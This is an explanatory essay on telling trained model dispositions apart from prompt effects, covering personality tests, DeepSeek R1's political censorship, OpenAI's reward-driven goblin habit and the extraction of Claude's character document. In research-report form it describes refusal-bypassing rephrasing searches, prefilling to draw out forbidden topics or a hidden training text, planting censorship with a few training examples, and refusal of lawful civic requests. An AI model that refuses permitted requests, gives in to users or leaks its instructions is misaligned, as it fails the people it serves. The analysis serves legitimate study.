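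Training also affects how models answer personality questionnaires. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested six small open models before and after post-training. Afterward, the models scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness and about 1 lower on neuroticism, and their Big Five answers varied 40 percent less. The prompts were the same for both versions, so post-training must have caused the change.

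But a model's description of itself poorly predicts how it behaves. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues also gave 12 post-trained models tasks adapted from psychology, including a gambling game with cards and a test of whether a model would drop its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. Only about 24 percent of the links between a questionnaire score and behavior in a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The largest model from Alibaba's Qwen family was an exception, with 82 percent of its links in the human direction. For the other models, the researchers could not rule out chance. Instructing a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but barely changed how often it gave in to the user.

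So post-training makes models tend to *describe* themselves as open and calm. To learn whether a model is calm in any other sense, researchers have to measure something other than its self-descriptions.

### Measuring choices and judgments

Response bias doesn't have to spoil every measurement. Kriegmair and Wulff (Wulff also worked on the study of 56 models) removed each model's general leaning from its ratings of words. A model's remaining peculiarities on 13 scales, such as morality and pleasantness, predicted its peculiarities on a fourteenth 1.7 to 3.4 times as well, on average, as other models' peculiarities did. A habit of giving high numbers would not produce this pattern. But each scale had only one prompt, so the study doesn't show whether the peculiarities would survive a change of wording.

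Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, measured the advice models give. They turned 155 questionnaire statements into 2,262 situational judgment tests, which are short scenarios with two possible courses of action. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. The people who judged this scenario all said to wait, while xAI's Grok 4 told the user to book. The 25 models replied in their own words instead of using rating scales or lettered options, and another model sorted the replies by the action they recommended.

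The models' advice didn't match their self-descriptions. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time in scenarios on which people disagreed. The self-ratings often didn't even predict which models would give more impulsive advice.

The advice was consistent, though. The researchers collected 20 replies from each model to each scenario. Even when human opinion was evenly split, more than 91 percent of a model's replies favored the same action on average. Ten models from different families, giving one reply each, reached at least 83 percent. (Ten coin tosses would average about 62 percent on the same measure.)

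The 20 replies all came from the same prompt, so their agreement rules out chance but not an effect of the wording. The prompt also required models to commit to one action, which may have turned slight preferences into firm ones. Different models mostly gave the same advice, which is more likely to reflect a disposition they share through similar training than an artifact of the prompt. People who read the same scenarios split evenly, so the scenarios did not determine the answer.

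Chang and colleagues compared models on kindness by having them answer questions from Reddit and then judge one another's answers. To guard against bias toward the first or second answer, the judges saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if a judge's preference flipped. Here too, the models' self-descriptions were a poor guide to how they ranked. Of eight models, Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score for kindness and came sixth, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave itself the lowest score and came third.

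In the test with five personas, the model accounted for only 21 percent of the variance. But the researchers also scored five models without any persona on three sets of questions: the Reddit posts, volunteers' messages to chatbots, and moral dilemmas. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on all three. In a standard decomposition of the variance in those scores, the model accounts for about 71 percent.

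In *Narrative Landscape*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied the choices models make when they plan a story. Six models each picked 20 story elements, such as features of the plot or setting, from a list of 200. They did this 160 times under each of three instructions, which asked for a story, a good story or a creative one. The researchers shuffled the list each time so that a preference for items near the top could not make a model look consistent.

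The researchers measured how much a model's picks overlapped from one run to the next. Under the basic instruction, the overlap works out to about 9 of the 20 elements for OpenAI's GPT-5 and about 3 for Alibaba's Qwen Max, compared with 2 for random picks. Differences between models were typically larger than differences between instructions. GPT-5 was a partial exception, since asking it for creativity reduced its overlap to about 8, a bigger change than the gap between some pairs of models.

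The table splits the variance in these three sets of scores. The shares in the last two rows follow from the published averages, and their interaction share includes any chance variation.

| Study | What was scored | What varied in the prompt | Model share | Prompt share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Kindness | Five personas | 21% | 79% together with interaction | (included at left) |
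| Chang and colleagues | Kindness | Three sets of questions | 71% | 0% | 29% |
| Jung and colleagues | Overlap between story plans | Three instructions | 83% | 2% | 15% |

The zero in the second row is there because kindness scores rank models against one another, so a set of questions can't raise or lower all of them at once. Even so, the first two rows show how much the model share depends on what the researchers change. A persona is an instruction about how to behave, so it predictably changes behavior. Differences between models are much easier to see when researchers change the questions instead, because each model then behaves as it normally would.

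The choice of score also matters. Overlap measures how much a model repeats the same story elements across runs, not which stories it prefers. When Jung and colleagues told GPT-5 to write as an optimist or as a pessimist, it chose very different elements, but the overlap between runs was nearly the same. The prompt changed the kind of story GPT-5 planned without changing its habit of returning to a narrow set of elements. Someone who looked only at the content of the stories would have attributed everything to the prompt and missed that habit.

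## DeepSeek's political refusals, in the app and in the model

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek's chatbot soon topped Apple's download charts, and users found that it would not discuss subjects such as the 1989 massacre at Tiananmen Square. Many concluded that the censorship was a filter in the app. If so, the refusals would stop when someone ran the model outside the app, which anyone with enough computing power could do because DeepSeek had published the weights. Blaming the app, like blaming the prompt, can overlook what training has put into the weights.

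### The filter in the app

Users' experiences fit the filter explanation well. In *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, Fortune reporter David Meyer (2025) described asking R1 about Tiananmen Square in the app. An account of the massacre began to appear, then was replaced by a message that the subject was out of scope. A model trained to refuse would presumably not have started to answer. A much smaller version of R1 that Fortune ran on a laptop answered the question.

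There was already a hint that the filter did not fully explain DeepSeek's behavior. The laptop version refused to answer whether China's president, Xi Jinping, had done anything bad, but it answered the same question about Donald Trump. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* mentions a user who ran DeepSeek locally and still got propaganda.

DeepSeek's service did have a content filter. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic between a browser and five Chinese chatbots in March 2025. They asked 80 sensitive questions in English and in two forms of written Chinese, repeating each version five times. DeepSeek's service, then running its general-purpose model V3, blocked 88 of the 240 versions at least once. Sometimes it blocked the question before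 the model had written anything. In other cases, the server sent most of an answer, followed by a signal that a content filter had cut it off. "Who is the leader of China?" could set off the filter because the answer contains Xi's name. The model had answered that question, so the refusal wasn't evidence of a tendency in its weights.

DeepSeek also filtered some questions asked outside the app. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) put questions on 646 sensitive topics to R1 through DeepSeek's API, which programmers use to connect their own software to the model. For some topics, the API returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. To test the weights without this filter, researchers had to run them on computers that DeepSeek didn't operate.

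### R1 without DeepSeek's software

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested the published weights. They began with an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, and R1 censored many of them. But OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 percent of the same prompts, many of which asked for something harmful that merely had a Chinese setting. Without this comparison, the researchers could have mistaken ordinary safety training for political censorship.

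They therefore built their own set. They took 96 categories of sensitive subjects from an archive of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. To cover these, they had GPT-4o write 1,164 questions and collected many more from Twitter and Reddit. They put every question to o3-mini-high, GPT-4o and a small Llama model, and discarded it if any of the three flagged it as unsafe. They then gave R1 the remaining questions and kept the roughly 10,030 that it censored.

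R1 censored 100 percent of the English set because the set included only questions that R1 censored. The set shows that R1 censors thousands of questions that other models accept, but it doesn't show how often R1 censors questions about China in general.

R1 normally writes its reasoning between two markers, but in the censored replies it left the space between them empty. In 97.3 percent of these replies, it then gave a stock statement favorable to China. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. The other 2.7 percent were open refusals, so counting only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

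Naseh and colleagues tested whether the censorship depended on particular questions, though they did not reword the original ones. They had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories. R1 censored all 30 in 66 categories and more than 90 percent in 86 categories. Even in the least censored category, the Great Leap Forward, it censored 67 percent. The new questions did not go through the check against other models, so some may have been questions that any model would refuse. Still, it is hard to attribute results this consistent to unlucky wording.

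Changing the task had a much larger effect. When the researchers asked R1 to summarize or translate 1,965 of the deleted articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, they saw no censorship. Direct questions seem to trigger the censorship, rather than the mere presence of a forbidden subject. Someone who had used R1 only for translation could honestly have reported that it was uncensored.

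The researchers also had GPT-4o translate the 10,030 questions. R1 censored 99.6 percent of them in Chinese, 81.3 percent in Korean and 61.2 percent in Farsi. Part of the drop may be due to how they chose the questions. R1's replies are partly random, so even in English it would answer some questions on a second try that it had censored once. But R1 still censored most of the questions in Farsi, so its censorship can't depend on a list of English keywords.

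### The small versions were different models

Naseh and colleagues also explain why R1 had seemed much less censored on laptops. The full model is far too large to run on one, so people ran the "distilled" versions, existing Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained further on about 800,000 examples. Their weights differ from R1's, and the six versions showed censorship on only 0.15 to 0.30 percent of the 10,030 questions. People who tried one at home were using a different model, although they thought they were running R1 without the app.

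Other models also differed from R1. DeepSeek's V3, running on Microsoft's cloud, censored 13.4 percent of the questions. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 when the researchers ran it themselves, but it was much stricter on its official website, so the filter explanation was largely right for QwQ. These comparisons are biased against R1, because its own replies determined which questions were in the set. A model with different triggers could get a low score and still censor a great deal.

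The best evidence that training can produce this behavior is an experiment by Naseh and colleagues, who trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored replies about Taiwan. With ten such replies, the model censored its answers to 82 percent of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5 percent. Its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the change. The censorship also spread to other subjects that are sensitive in China.

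The search company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove the censorship, using 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship when they gave the retrained model their 10,030 questions. Training can therefore both create and remove the behavior, though neither result shows which step of DeepSeek's own training caused it.

DeepSeek had a reason to use both a filter and training. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that Chinese rules in effect since August 2023 require AI companies to prevent illegal content by screening it and by retraining their models. The prohibited content includes material that harms the nation's image. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models through APIs. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36 percent of them, while the five models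 from outside China refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply less willing to answer questions in general. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the difference.

Some political slant could also come from pre-training, since models learn from text that governments influence. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. But if Chinese text were the whole explanation, refusals would depend mainly on the language of the question. Pan and Xu found that switching between Chinese and English made much less difference than switching between Chinese and foreign models. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language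 Models*, a small test of statements about Taiwan's sovereignty, Ko (2026) found that DeepSeek's chat model followed Beijing's line more often in English, passing one of ten prompts compared with five in Chinese. Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, wrote the pass criteria and did most of the scoring, so the result is limited evidence.

### One request in three settings

Comparing models doesn't settle whether a model is reacting to China or to political requests in general. To separate these explanations in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 lawful, nonviolent requests from an ordinary citizen, such as for help organizing a petition or writing an opinion piece. Each request had three versions that differed only in the names of two cities and the government. For example, one version of a request about tax reform mentioned Suzhou and Chongqing, another Toronto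 and Vancouver, and the third the invented towns of Pinehill and Lakeside.

They tested ten models, including four from Chinese companies and four from American ones. The table shows how often these eight refused in English.

| | China | Foreign country | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

For the Chinese models, moving a request from a foreign country to China raised the refusal rate by about 62 percentage points. The fictional towns show that naming a place was not enough to cause this increase. DeepSeek had the largest gap of the four, refusing 65 of 72 requests for China (90.3 percent) and 8 of 72 for foreign countries (11.1 percent).

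Both the model and the prompt matter here. In a standard decomposition of the six averages in the table, the group of models accounts for about 45 percent of the variance, the setting for 46 percent and the interaction for 9 percent. The interaction is fairly small because the American models were also more cautious about China. DeepSeek's refusals mostly disappear when the city names change, but the same change moved the American models by only 23 points, so DeepSeek's behavior depends on something about DeepSeek as well as on the names.

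Liu and colleagues warn that they can't tell whether the cause is in the weights or in the software that serves the model. They reached the models through providers' services and counted platform blocks as refusals. They note that the gap also appeared in two small models with published weights, but it was only about 15 points there, and one of them was Meta's Llama. The test of R1's published weights is better evidence on this question, although Liu and colleagues don't specify which version of DeepSeek they used.

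When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in open refusals shrank to about 18 points. But the Chinese models gave evasive or heavily qualified help in about 22 percent of their political answers, compared with 2 percent in English. The gap was 32 points when those answers were counted along with open refusals.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the Chinese models refused because they couldn't tell harmless criticism from an attempt to organize a crowd. They showed the models the same requests in Chinese and asked only whether each involved organizing people. DeepSeek never refused this task, and its labels matched the researchers' at least 97 percent of the time on the requests they compared. As with R1's translations, a sensitive subject did not trigger a refusal when the task was something other than answering or helping.

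### Finding the triggers without a list

Ordinary use might not reveal any of this. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals across a broad range of social issues from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent of prompts in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese, between GPT-5 at 1.2 percent and GPT-4.1 at 3.9 percent. It differed from them in that its refusals were concentrated on topics that are sensitive in China.

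Researchers knew to look there because they knew how Chinese censorship works. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding such topics when nobody knows what to look for. The researchers write the first words of the model's reply themselves, so that the model continues with a list of subjects it treats as off limits. They then use each new subject to start another list, much as a search engine finds web pages by following links.

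A list obtained this way could reflect what the researchers' opening words suggested, so they test each subject separately. The model writes six requests about the subject, and the researchers then submit them to the model in the normal way. If it refuses at least half the time, they count the subject as forbidden.

The researchers checked the method on Tulu 3, a small open model whose developers have published its safety training data. The search found about 83 percent of the 36 kinds of request that Tulu had learned to refuse, while asking the model for a list found 77 percent. Asking the largest distilled version of R1, which has 70 billion parameters, did not reveal the political topics, but the search found refusals about Taiwan, Tibet, protests, human rights and censorship. The Llama model from which DeepSeek had made this version did not refuse those topics, which suggests that the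 refusals came from DeepSeek's further training.

This seems to conflict with Naseh and colleagues, who found censorship in only 0.15 percent of the same distilled model's replies. But the search looked for anything the model would refuse, while Naseh and colleagues measured the rate of censorship on a fixed set of questions. The search also used requests that the model wrote itself, which may have come closer to what triggers its refusals than questions from Twitter and Reddit. These differences may not fully explain the disagreement, since both studies covered Taiwan and Tiananmen. The safest conclusion is that the distilled model kept some of the tendency, and that how much of it appears depends heavily on the questions.

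### Signs of refusal inside the model

In a balanced sample of 300 replies from the distilled model, Rager and colleagues found that 96 percent of refusals had no reasoning. But only about 60 percent of the replies without reasoning were refusals. Others were short answers to harmless questions or long statements of the Chinese government's position. Rager and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that the model had memorized its replies.

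Missing reasoning could cause the refusals or just be a symptom of them. To find out, Rager and colleagues forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions. It refused only three, including one about types of tea and where they come from. Skipping the reasoning is therefore usually not enough to produce a refusal, so the subject of the question must matter too.

They also compared the scores that the model gives to "Sorry", a common start to its refusals, and to "Okay" before it picks the next word. The difference was on average 3.4 times as large when the reasoning was missing, which they take as evidence that skipping it pushes the model toward refusal. This follows only if "Sorry" had the higher score to begin with. These scores come from the last step of the model's computation, so they don't show where in the network the refusal arises or how the model recognizes a forbidden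 subject.

Perplexity also retrained the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 to remove the censorship. At full precision, the retrained model refused none of the ten groups of political topics that Rager and colleagues used for comparison. But companies often store weights as less precise numbers to save computing power, and when the researchers tested such a copy, it refused all ten. Perplexity was using the less precise copy in its own product and had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. Rounding the weights brought the refusals back, so the retraining seems to have masked the tendency without fully erasing it.

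### A stable tendency that is easy to get around

R1's censorship was consistent across thousands of questions, but it was not hard to defeat. Naseh and colleagues found a method that got the unmodified weights to answer 97.9 percent of their questions in full. Liu and colleagues took a separate set of political prompts and ran an automated search for rephrasings that kept a request's meaning but overcame the refusal. In preliminary results, the search succeeded on 87.5 percent of the requests that DeepSeek had refused in English, compared with 8.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Across the models, refusal rate was almost unrelated to how well the refusals withstood rephrasing.

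Rewording removed the refusals, but this does not show that they were a prompt artifact, because the search could try up to 64 versions of each request and needed only one to succeed. A tendency can survive ordinary rewording and still give way to a search for any wording that defeats it. Most people who ask R1 a plain question about Tiananmen Square will not make 64 attempts, so the model's usual response matters most to them.

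## The goblin habit in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

OpenAI's GPT-5 models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures, mostly in metaphors. One ChatGPT setting accounted for most of the mentions, so OpenAI could have blamed the setting and missed that the habit was trained into the models. People made a similar mistake when they blamed R1's refusals on DeepSeek's app, which did have a filter, and missed the tendency to refuse in the model's weights.

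OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) recounts the history of the habit. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming, but the increase with GPT-5.4, in March 2026, was much sharper.

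Users had noticed the habit too. That month, pants2 asked about it on the forum Hacker News in a post titled *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, and one person reported seeing the words about once an hour. Others guessed that the model had picked up engineers' slang for mysterious faults, or that OpenAI had planted the words as a watermark. An engineer with 20 years' experience replied that they had never heard the slang at work.

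### A setting with two thirds of the mentions

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and OpenAI found in its second analysis that creature words were especially common in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy". This setting added a system prompt that described the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and instructed it to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin".

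Suppose that 100,000 responses contain 300 mentions. (The 300 is invented, but the ratio is the same for any total.) The 2,500 Nerdy responses contain 200 of them, or one for every 12.5 responses. The other 97,500 contain 100, or one for every 975. Nerdy responses therefore average about 78 times as many mentions as the others.

The Nerdy prompt cannot account for all the goblin mentions, because a third of them came from responses without it. Replacing every Nerdy response with an ordinary one would have reduced the total by about 66 percent. The prompt was still easy to blame for the whole habit, since it asked for playful language and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped when OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March.

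The part of the Nerdy personality prompt that OpenAI published asks for playfulness and doesn't mention goblins. Something else must have made the model joke about goblins so often, even when it was using that prompt.

### The same setting in two models

PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports figures from OpenAI's chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Goblin mentions rose by 3,881 percent under Nerdy, 737 percent under Quirky, 265 percent under Friendly and 64 percent under Default. They fell only under Efficient and Professional.

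A rise of 3,881 percent means about 40 times as many mentions under the same setting. OpenAI doesn't say whether it changed the Nerdy prompt between the two models. If the prompt stayed the same, it can't explain the increase.

These figures are enough to make a rough version of the earlier tables, which separated the effect of the model from that of the prompt. The table below shows mentions per response relative to GPT-5.4 under Default, which is set to 1. The values are based on the assumptions that the ratio of 78 applies to GPT-5.4 and that Default is typical of the other settings.

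| | Nerdy | Default |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78 | 1 |

The Nerdy setting multiplied goblin mentions by about 3 in GPT-5.2 and by 78 in GPT-5.4. The model, the prompt and their interaction each account for about a third of the variance, as in the earlier table with one high cell. The Nerdy prompt did cause the increase, but the size of its effect depended on the model, just as whether a blow breaks a glass depends on how fragile the glass is.

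Mentions also rose steeply under Quirky and Friendly, which had their own instructions, so the habit seems to go with a playful or chatty manner more than with the exact words of the Nerdy prompt. An experiment could test this by changing the condition a little at a time. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which is about rewarding misbehavior in training, has suitable materials. In the opening message used in training, "John" claims to grade the model's answers and to give low scores for hedging. One variant rewords the message, another changes John to Maria, and a third adds that John is off duty and isn't scoring. A habit tied to the wording should disappear when the message is reworded, while one tied to being graded should persist but weaken when John is off duty.

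### The reward behind the habit

OpenAI then looked at its training, which only OpenAI could do. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that uses rewards to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited.

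That percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. The comparison also doesn't prove that the reward favored the word itself. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favored the playfulness. OpenAI could have checked by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answer again, but it doesn't mention such a test in its account. Training would have made goblins more common in either case.

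The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit had spread, OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. This comparison, a version of the before-and-after-training test, is the best evidence in this case that the prompt explanation was incomplete.

An equal proportional rise can be easy to miss when the starting rate is low. In the invented example above, a doubling would take Nerdy responses from 80 mentions per 1,000 to 160, and other responses from about 1 to about 2. The second increase is so small that an observer might well conclude nothing had changed outside the Nerdy setting.

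In the chart of finished models, however, the rise was far less even, at 3,881 percent under Nerdy and 64 percent under Default. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Other parts of training may have suppressed the habit in ordinary answers, or users who chose Nerdy may have asked questions more likely to prompt it. The habit did spread, but the near-equal rise in training samples probably overstates how much of it most users saw.

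Goblins and gremlins were more common in GPT-5.5's answers than in GPT-5.4's, with GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses excluded. The Nerdy prompt can't have caused GPT-5.5's habit, because OpenAI never launched that model with the Nerdy setting. But the comparison doesn't show that the Nerdy reward caused it, because the two models differ in many ways.

### From reward to training data and back

Dubiński and colleagues' models gave their bad answers mostly to prompts that resembled the flawed code they had trained on. The goblin habit spread more easily to other prompts. One reason is that a model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training under one prompt can change its answers under others. The near-equal rise during training suggests that some of the spread happened this way.

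OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for fine-tuning. If the reward favors playful answers and some of those mention goblins, goblins will be overrepresented among the examples. The next model imitates these examples and mentions goblins more often, and some of its goblin answers end up in the next set of examples.

A small preference can grow quickly in such a loop. Suppose that 2 percent of a model's answers contain a creature word, and that developers keep 60 percent of those answers for later training but only 40 percent of the rest. Creature words then appear in 3 percent of the training examples. If the next model copies that rate and developers select in the same way, the rate rises to 4.4 percent, and after ten rounds it exceeds 50 percent. These numbers are invented, and in practice other rewards would probably counteract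 the growth long before then. The loop can also spread the habit beyond the Nerdy prompt, because if developers store the examples without that prompt, the model learns to write that way for everyone.

OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. This supports the feedback loop explanation, but OpenAI doesn't report training a model with those examples removed and everything else unchanged, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the data.

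The account also doesn't explain where the first goblins came from. A reward can only reinforce a word that the model already uses sometimes. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blog, dates the first mentions of creatures in its author's chats to late March 2025, and considers the self-mocking "goblins" of Tumblr and Reddit as a possible source. If the habit began before the Nerdy training, something else must have started it before the reward amplified it.

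### What each remedy left in place

Retiring the Nerdy setting removed the strongest trigger but left the weights unchanged. One GPT-5.5 user described their experience in a comment on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an outsider's investigation of the habit. The user had asked the model for a wry sense of humor, and its reply included a goblin. After the user said they liked it, goblins and tiny hats appeared every other turn.

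GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company used Codex's developer prompt, its own instructions to the model, to tell GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". An instruction like this is quick to add and affects only the product that contains it. It hides the habit but doesn't remove it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instructions, for users who wanted the model to keep mentioning the creatures.

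PC Gamer fairly called the ban a "band aid solution", though OpenAI did not rely on it alone. A ban on words may also leave the underlying style untouched, so a model that can't compare a bug to a goblin may make another whimsical comparison instead. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that lists of banned words can change a model's wording without changing its judgments.

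Removing the reward addresses the source of the habit, but only for later training. It doesn't change models that already have the habit, and a new model could still learn it from stored examples that mention goblins. OpenAI therefore also filtered creature words out of its training data. This requires someone to know which words to look for, so the filter would miss a verbal tic that nobody had noticed. A careless filter would also remove legitimate mentions of frogs.

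Only the last two remedies should make a future model less inclined to mention goblins. OpenAI published its account too early to report how well they worked. Wu and colleagues, whose review covers work up to October 1, 2026, found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest models.

### What outsiders could have found

Anyone could read the ban in Codex's public files. Random Chaos' *OpenAI's Codex system prompt bans GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins* reports that the instructions for earlier models in the same file did not contain it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the academic Ethan Mollick, who reasoned that companies keep such prompts short, so the model would probably mention goblins a lot without the ban. This was a good inference from limited evidence. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* suggested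 instead that whoever wrote the ban had not recognized old engineering slang.

Arena, a site where people compare models' replies, had better evidence. It posted a plot of how often successive GPT models used creature words, and it had not told the models to avoid such words. If the words become more common from model to model while the site's instructions stay the same, the models are the most likely cause, although users' questions may also have changed.

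*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* instead argued against a training cause, based on a few short prompts put to five GPT models ten times each. When asked for a favorite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the models mentioned goblins in 2 of 50 replies. The post leaned toward explaining the habit as a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out. A commenter later linked to OpenAI's account of the habit and wrote that the writer Scott Alexander seemed to have been right in guessing that training overemphasized some raters' taste for goblin imagery.

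The test asked for one-word answers, so it could not detect the models' habit of using goblins as metaphors in explanations. The author also repeated the prompts with Codex's instructions, which included the ban, so the lack of goblins in those answers shows very little.

Ten tries are also far too few for a rare word. If one ordinary reply in 1,000 mentions a goblin, ten replies will almost certainly contain none, and a tester needs about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Detecting a 64 percent rise from that level would take around 50,000 replies from each model. Far fewer are needed with the playful Nerdy prompt, where about 100 replies per model would usually be enough to detect a fortyfold rise at the invented rates used above. An outsider with access to both models could have shown within a day that the habit depended on the model as well as the setting, by testing each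 model with the published part of that prompt, a neutral prompt and a differently worded request for humor.

Such a test needs careful records, because a company can change the model behind a name. Wu and colleagues note that Xiaomi did so on September 25, 2026, and they recommend recording the exact model, the time, the instructions and the share of replies that contain the expression. They also point out that users' reports can't isolate what in training caused a habit. That requires the reward scores and the training data, which OpenAI has not released. Outsiders could have shown that GPT-5.4 had a trained disposition to mention goblins, but they have to rely on OpenAI's account of the reward that encouraged it.

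The habit did little harm, and it was unusually easy to study because anyone can count the word "goblin". If a reward for friendliness made a model slightly more likely to agree with false claims, the change would be harder to study because there would be no single word to search for.

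## Claude's recited character document and experiments in character training

Anthropic deliberately trains its Claude models to have a particular character, whereas OpenAI never intended its models to talk about goblins. In November 2025, a user found a trace of Anthropic's character training that at first looked like something the model had made up.

### The "soul overview"

On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, Richard Weiss asked the model for its system prompt. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes his account. Claude models since Claude 4 had tended to invent sections when he did this, but several of the new model's replies included a section called "soul_overview", which sounded unusually specific to him. When he asked for that section, he got a guide to how Claude should behave and why, which was 11,000 words long according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally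 Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'*.

Experienced users had good reason to suspect that the "soul overview" was a hallucination, which is fluent text without a factual basis. If so, it would have been a prompt artifact, produced by the request for hidden instructions. A language model can write something that looks like a secret document whether or not one exists.

Weiss had the model write the reply ten more times, and the only difference he saw was a missing remark in parentheses. An invented text should vary much more, because a model usually picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. If two versions of an invented text had a 99 percent chance of agreeing on each token, they would match over a 1,000-token passage only about once in 23,000 tries.

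Matches between different conversations are better evidence than ten replies to the same prompt, because something in that one conversation could have determined the text. In comments on the forum LessWrong, Weiss pointed out that some passages were identical word for word despite different starting contexts, and linked to a comparison with another user's version. Gizmodo reports that people on Reddit also got identical snippets.

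Replies in the chat app varied too much for Weiss to recover the whole document, so he used the API to write the start of the reply himself and let the model continue. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* describes how he pieced the text together from several copies of Claude. When he continued past what seemed to be the end, 20 attempts of a few tokens each showed no agreement, so the method didn't produce agreement by itself.

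Weiss conceded that he couldn't strictly rule out a "consistent hallucination". In early December, Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" and that "we did train Claude on it", including in supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. She added that most of the extracted versions were faithful, though not always completely accurate. Anthropic's staff had nicknamed the document the "soul doc", and the model had evidently learned the name.

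Willison was sensible to wait for this confirmation before reporting the story, since models often invent such sections. But anyone who had dismissed the text as a hallucination would have made the reverse attribution error.

### What the recitation shows

Anthropic published a revised version in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) still describes the company's "peculiar position" and its "calculated bet" on developing a technology it considers dangerous, in much the same words as the text Weiss recovered. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts the new version at more than 35,000 tokens, compared with about 14,000 for the recited text. The differences between the two texts don't show how accurate the recitation was, because Anthropic had kept revising the document.

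Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude uses the constitution to write training data for future models. Some of this data helps a model learn what the constitution contains, while other data consists of replies that fit its values or rankings of possible replies. A model could learn to recite the constitution from the first kind without learning nearly as much about how to behave from the rest.

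Weiss's discovery therefore shows that Claude Opus 4.5 has a narrow disposition to reproduce a certain text when given the right opening. Training clearly left a trace in the weights. But the recitation doesn't show that the model is honest with users or accepts human oversight, as the text prescribes, because a model can recite a text without following it.

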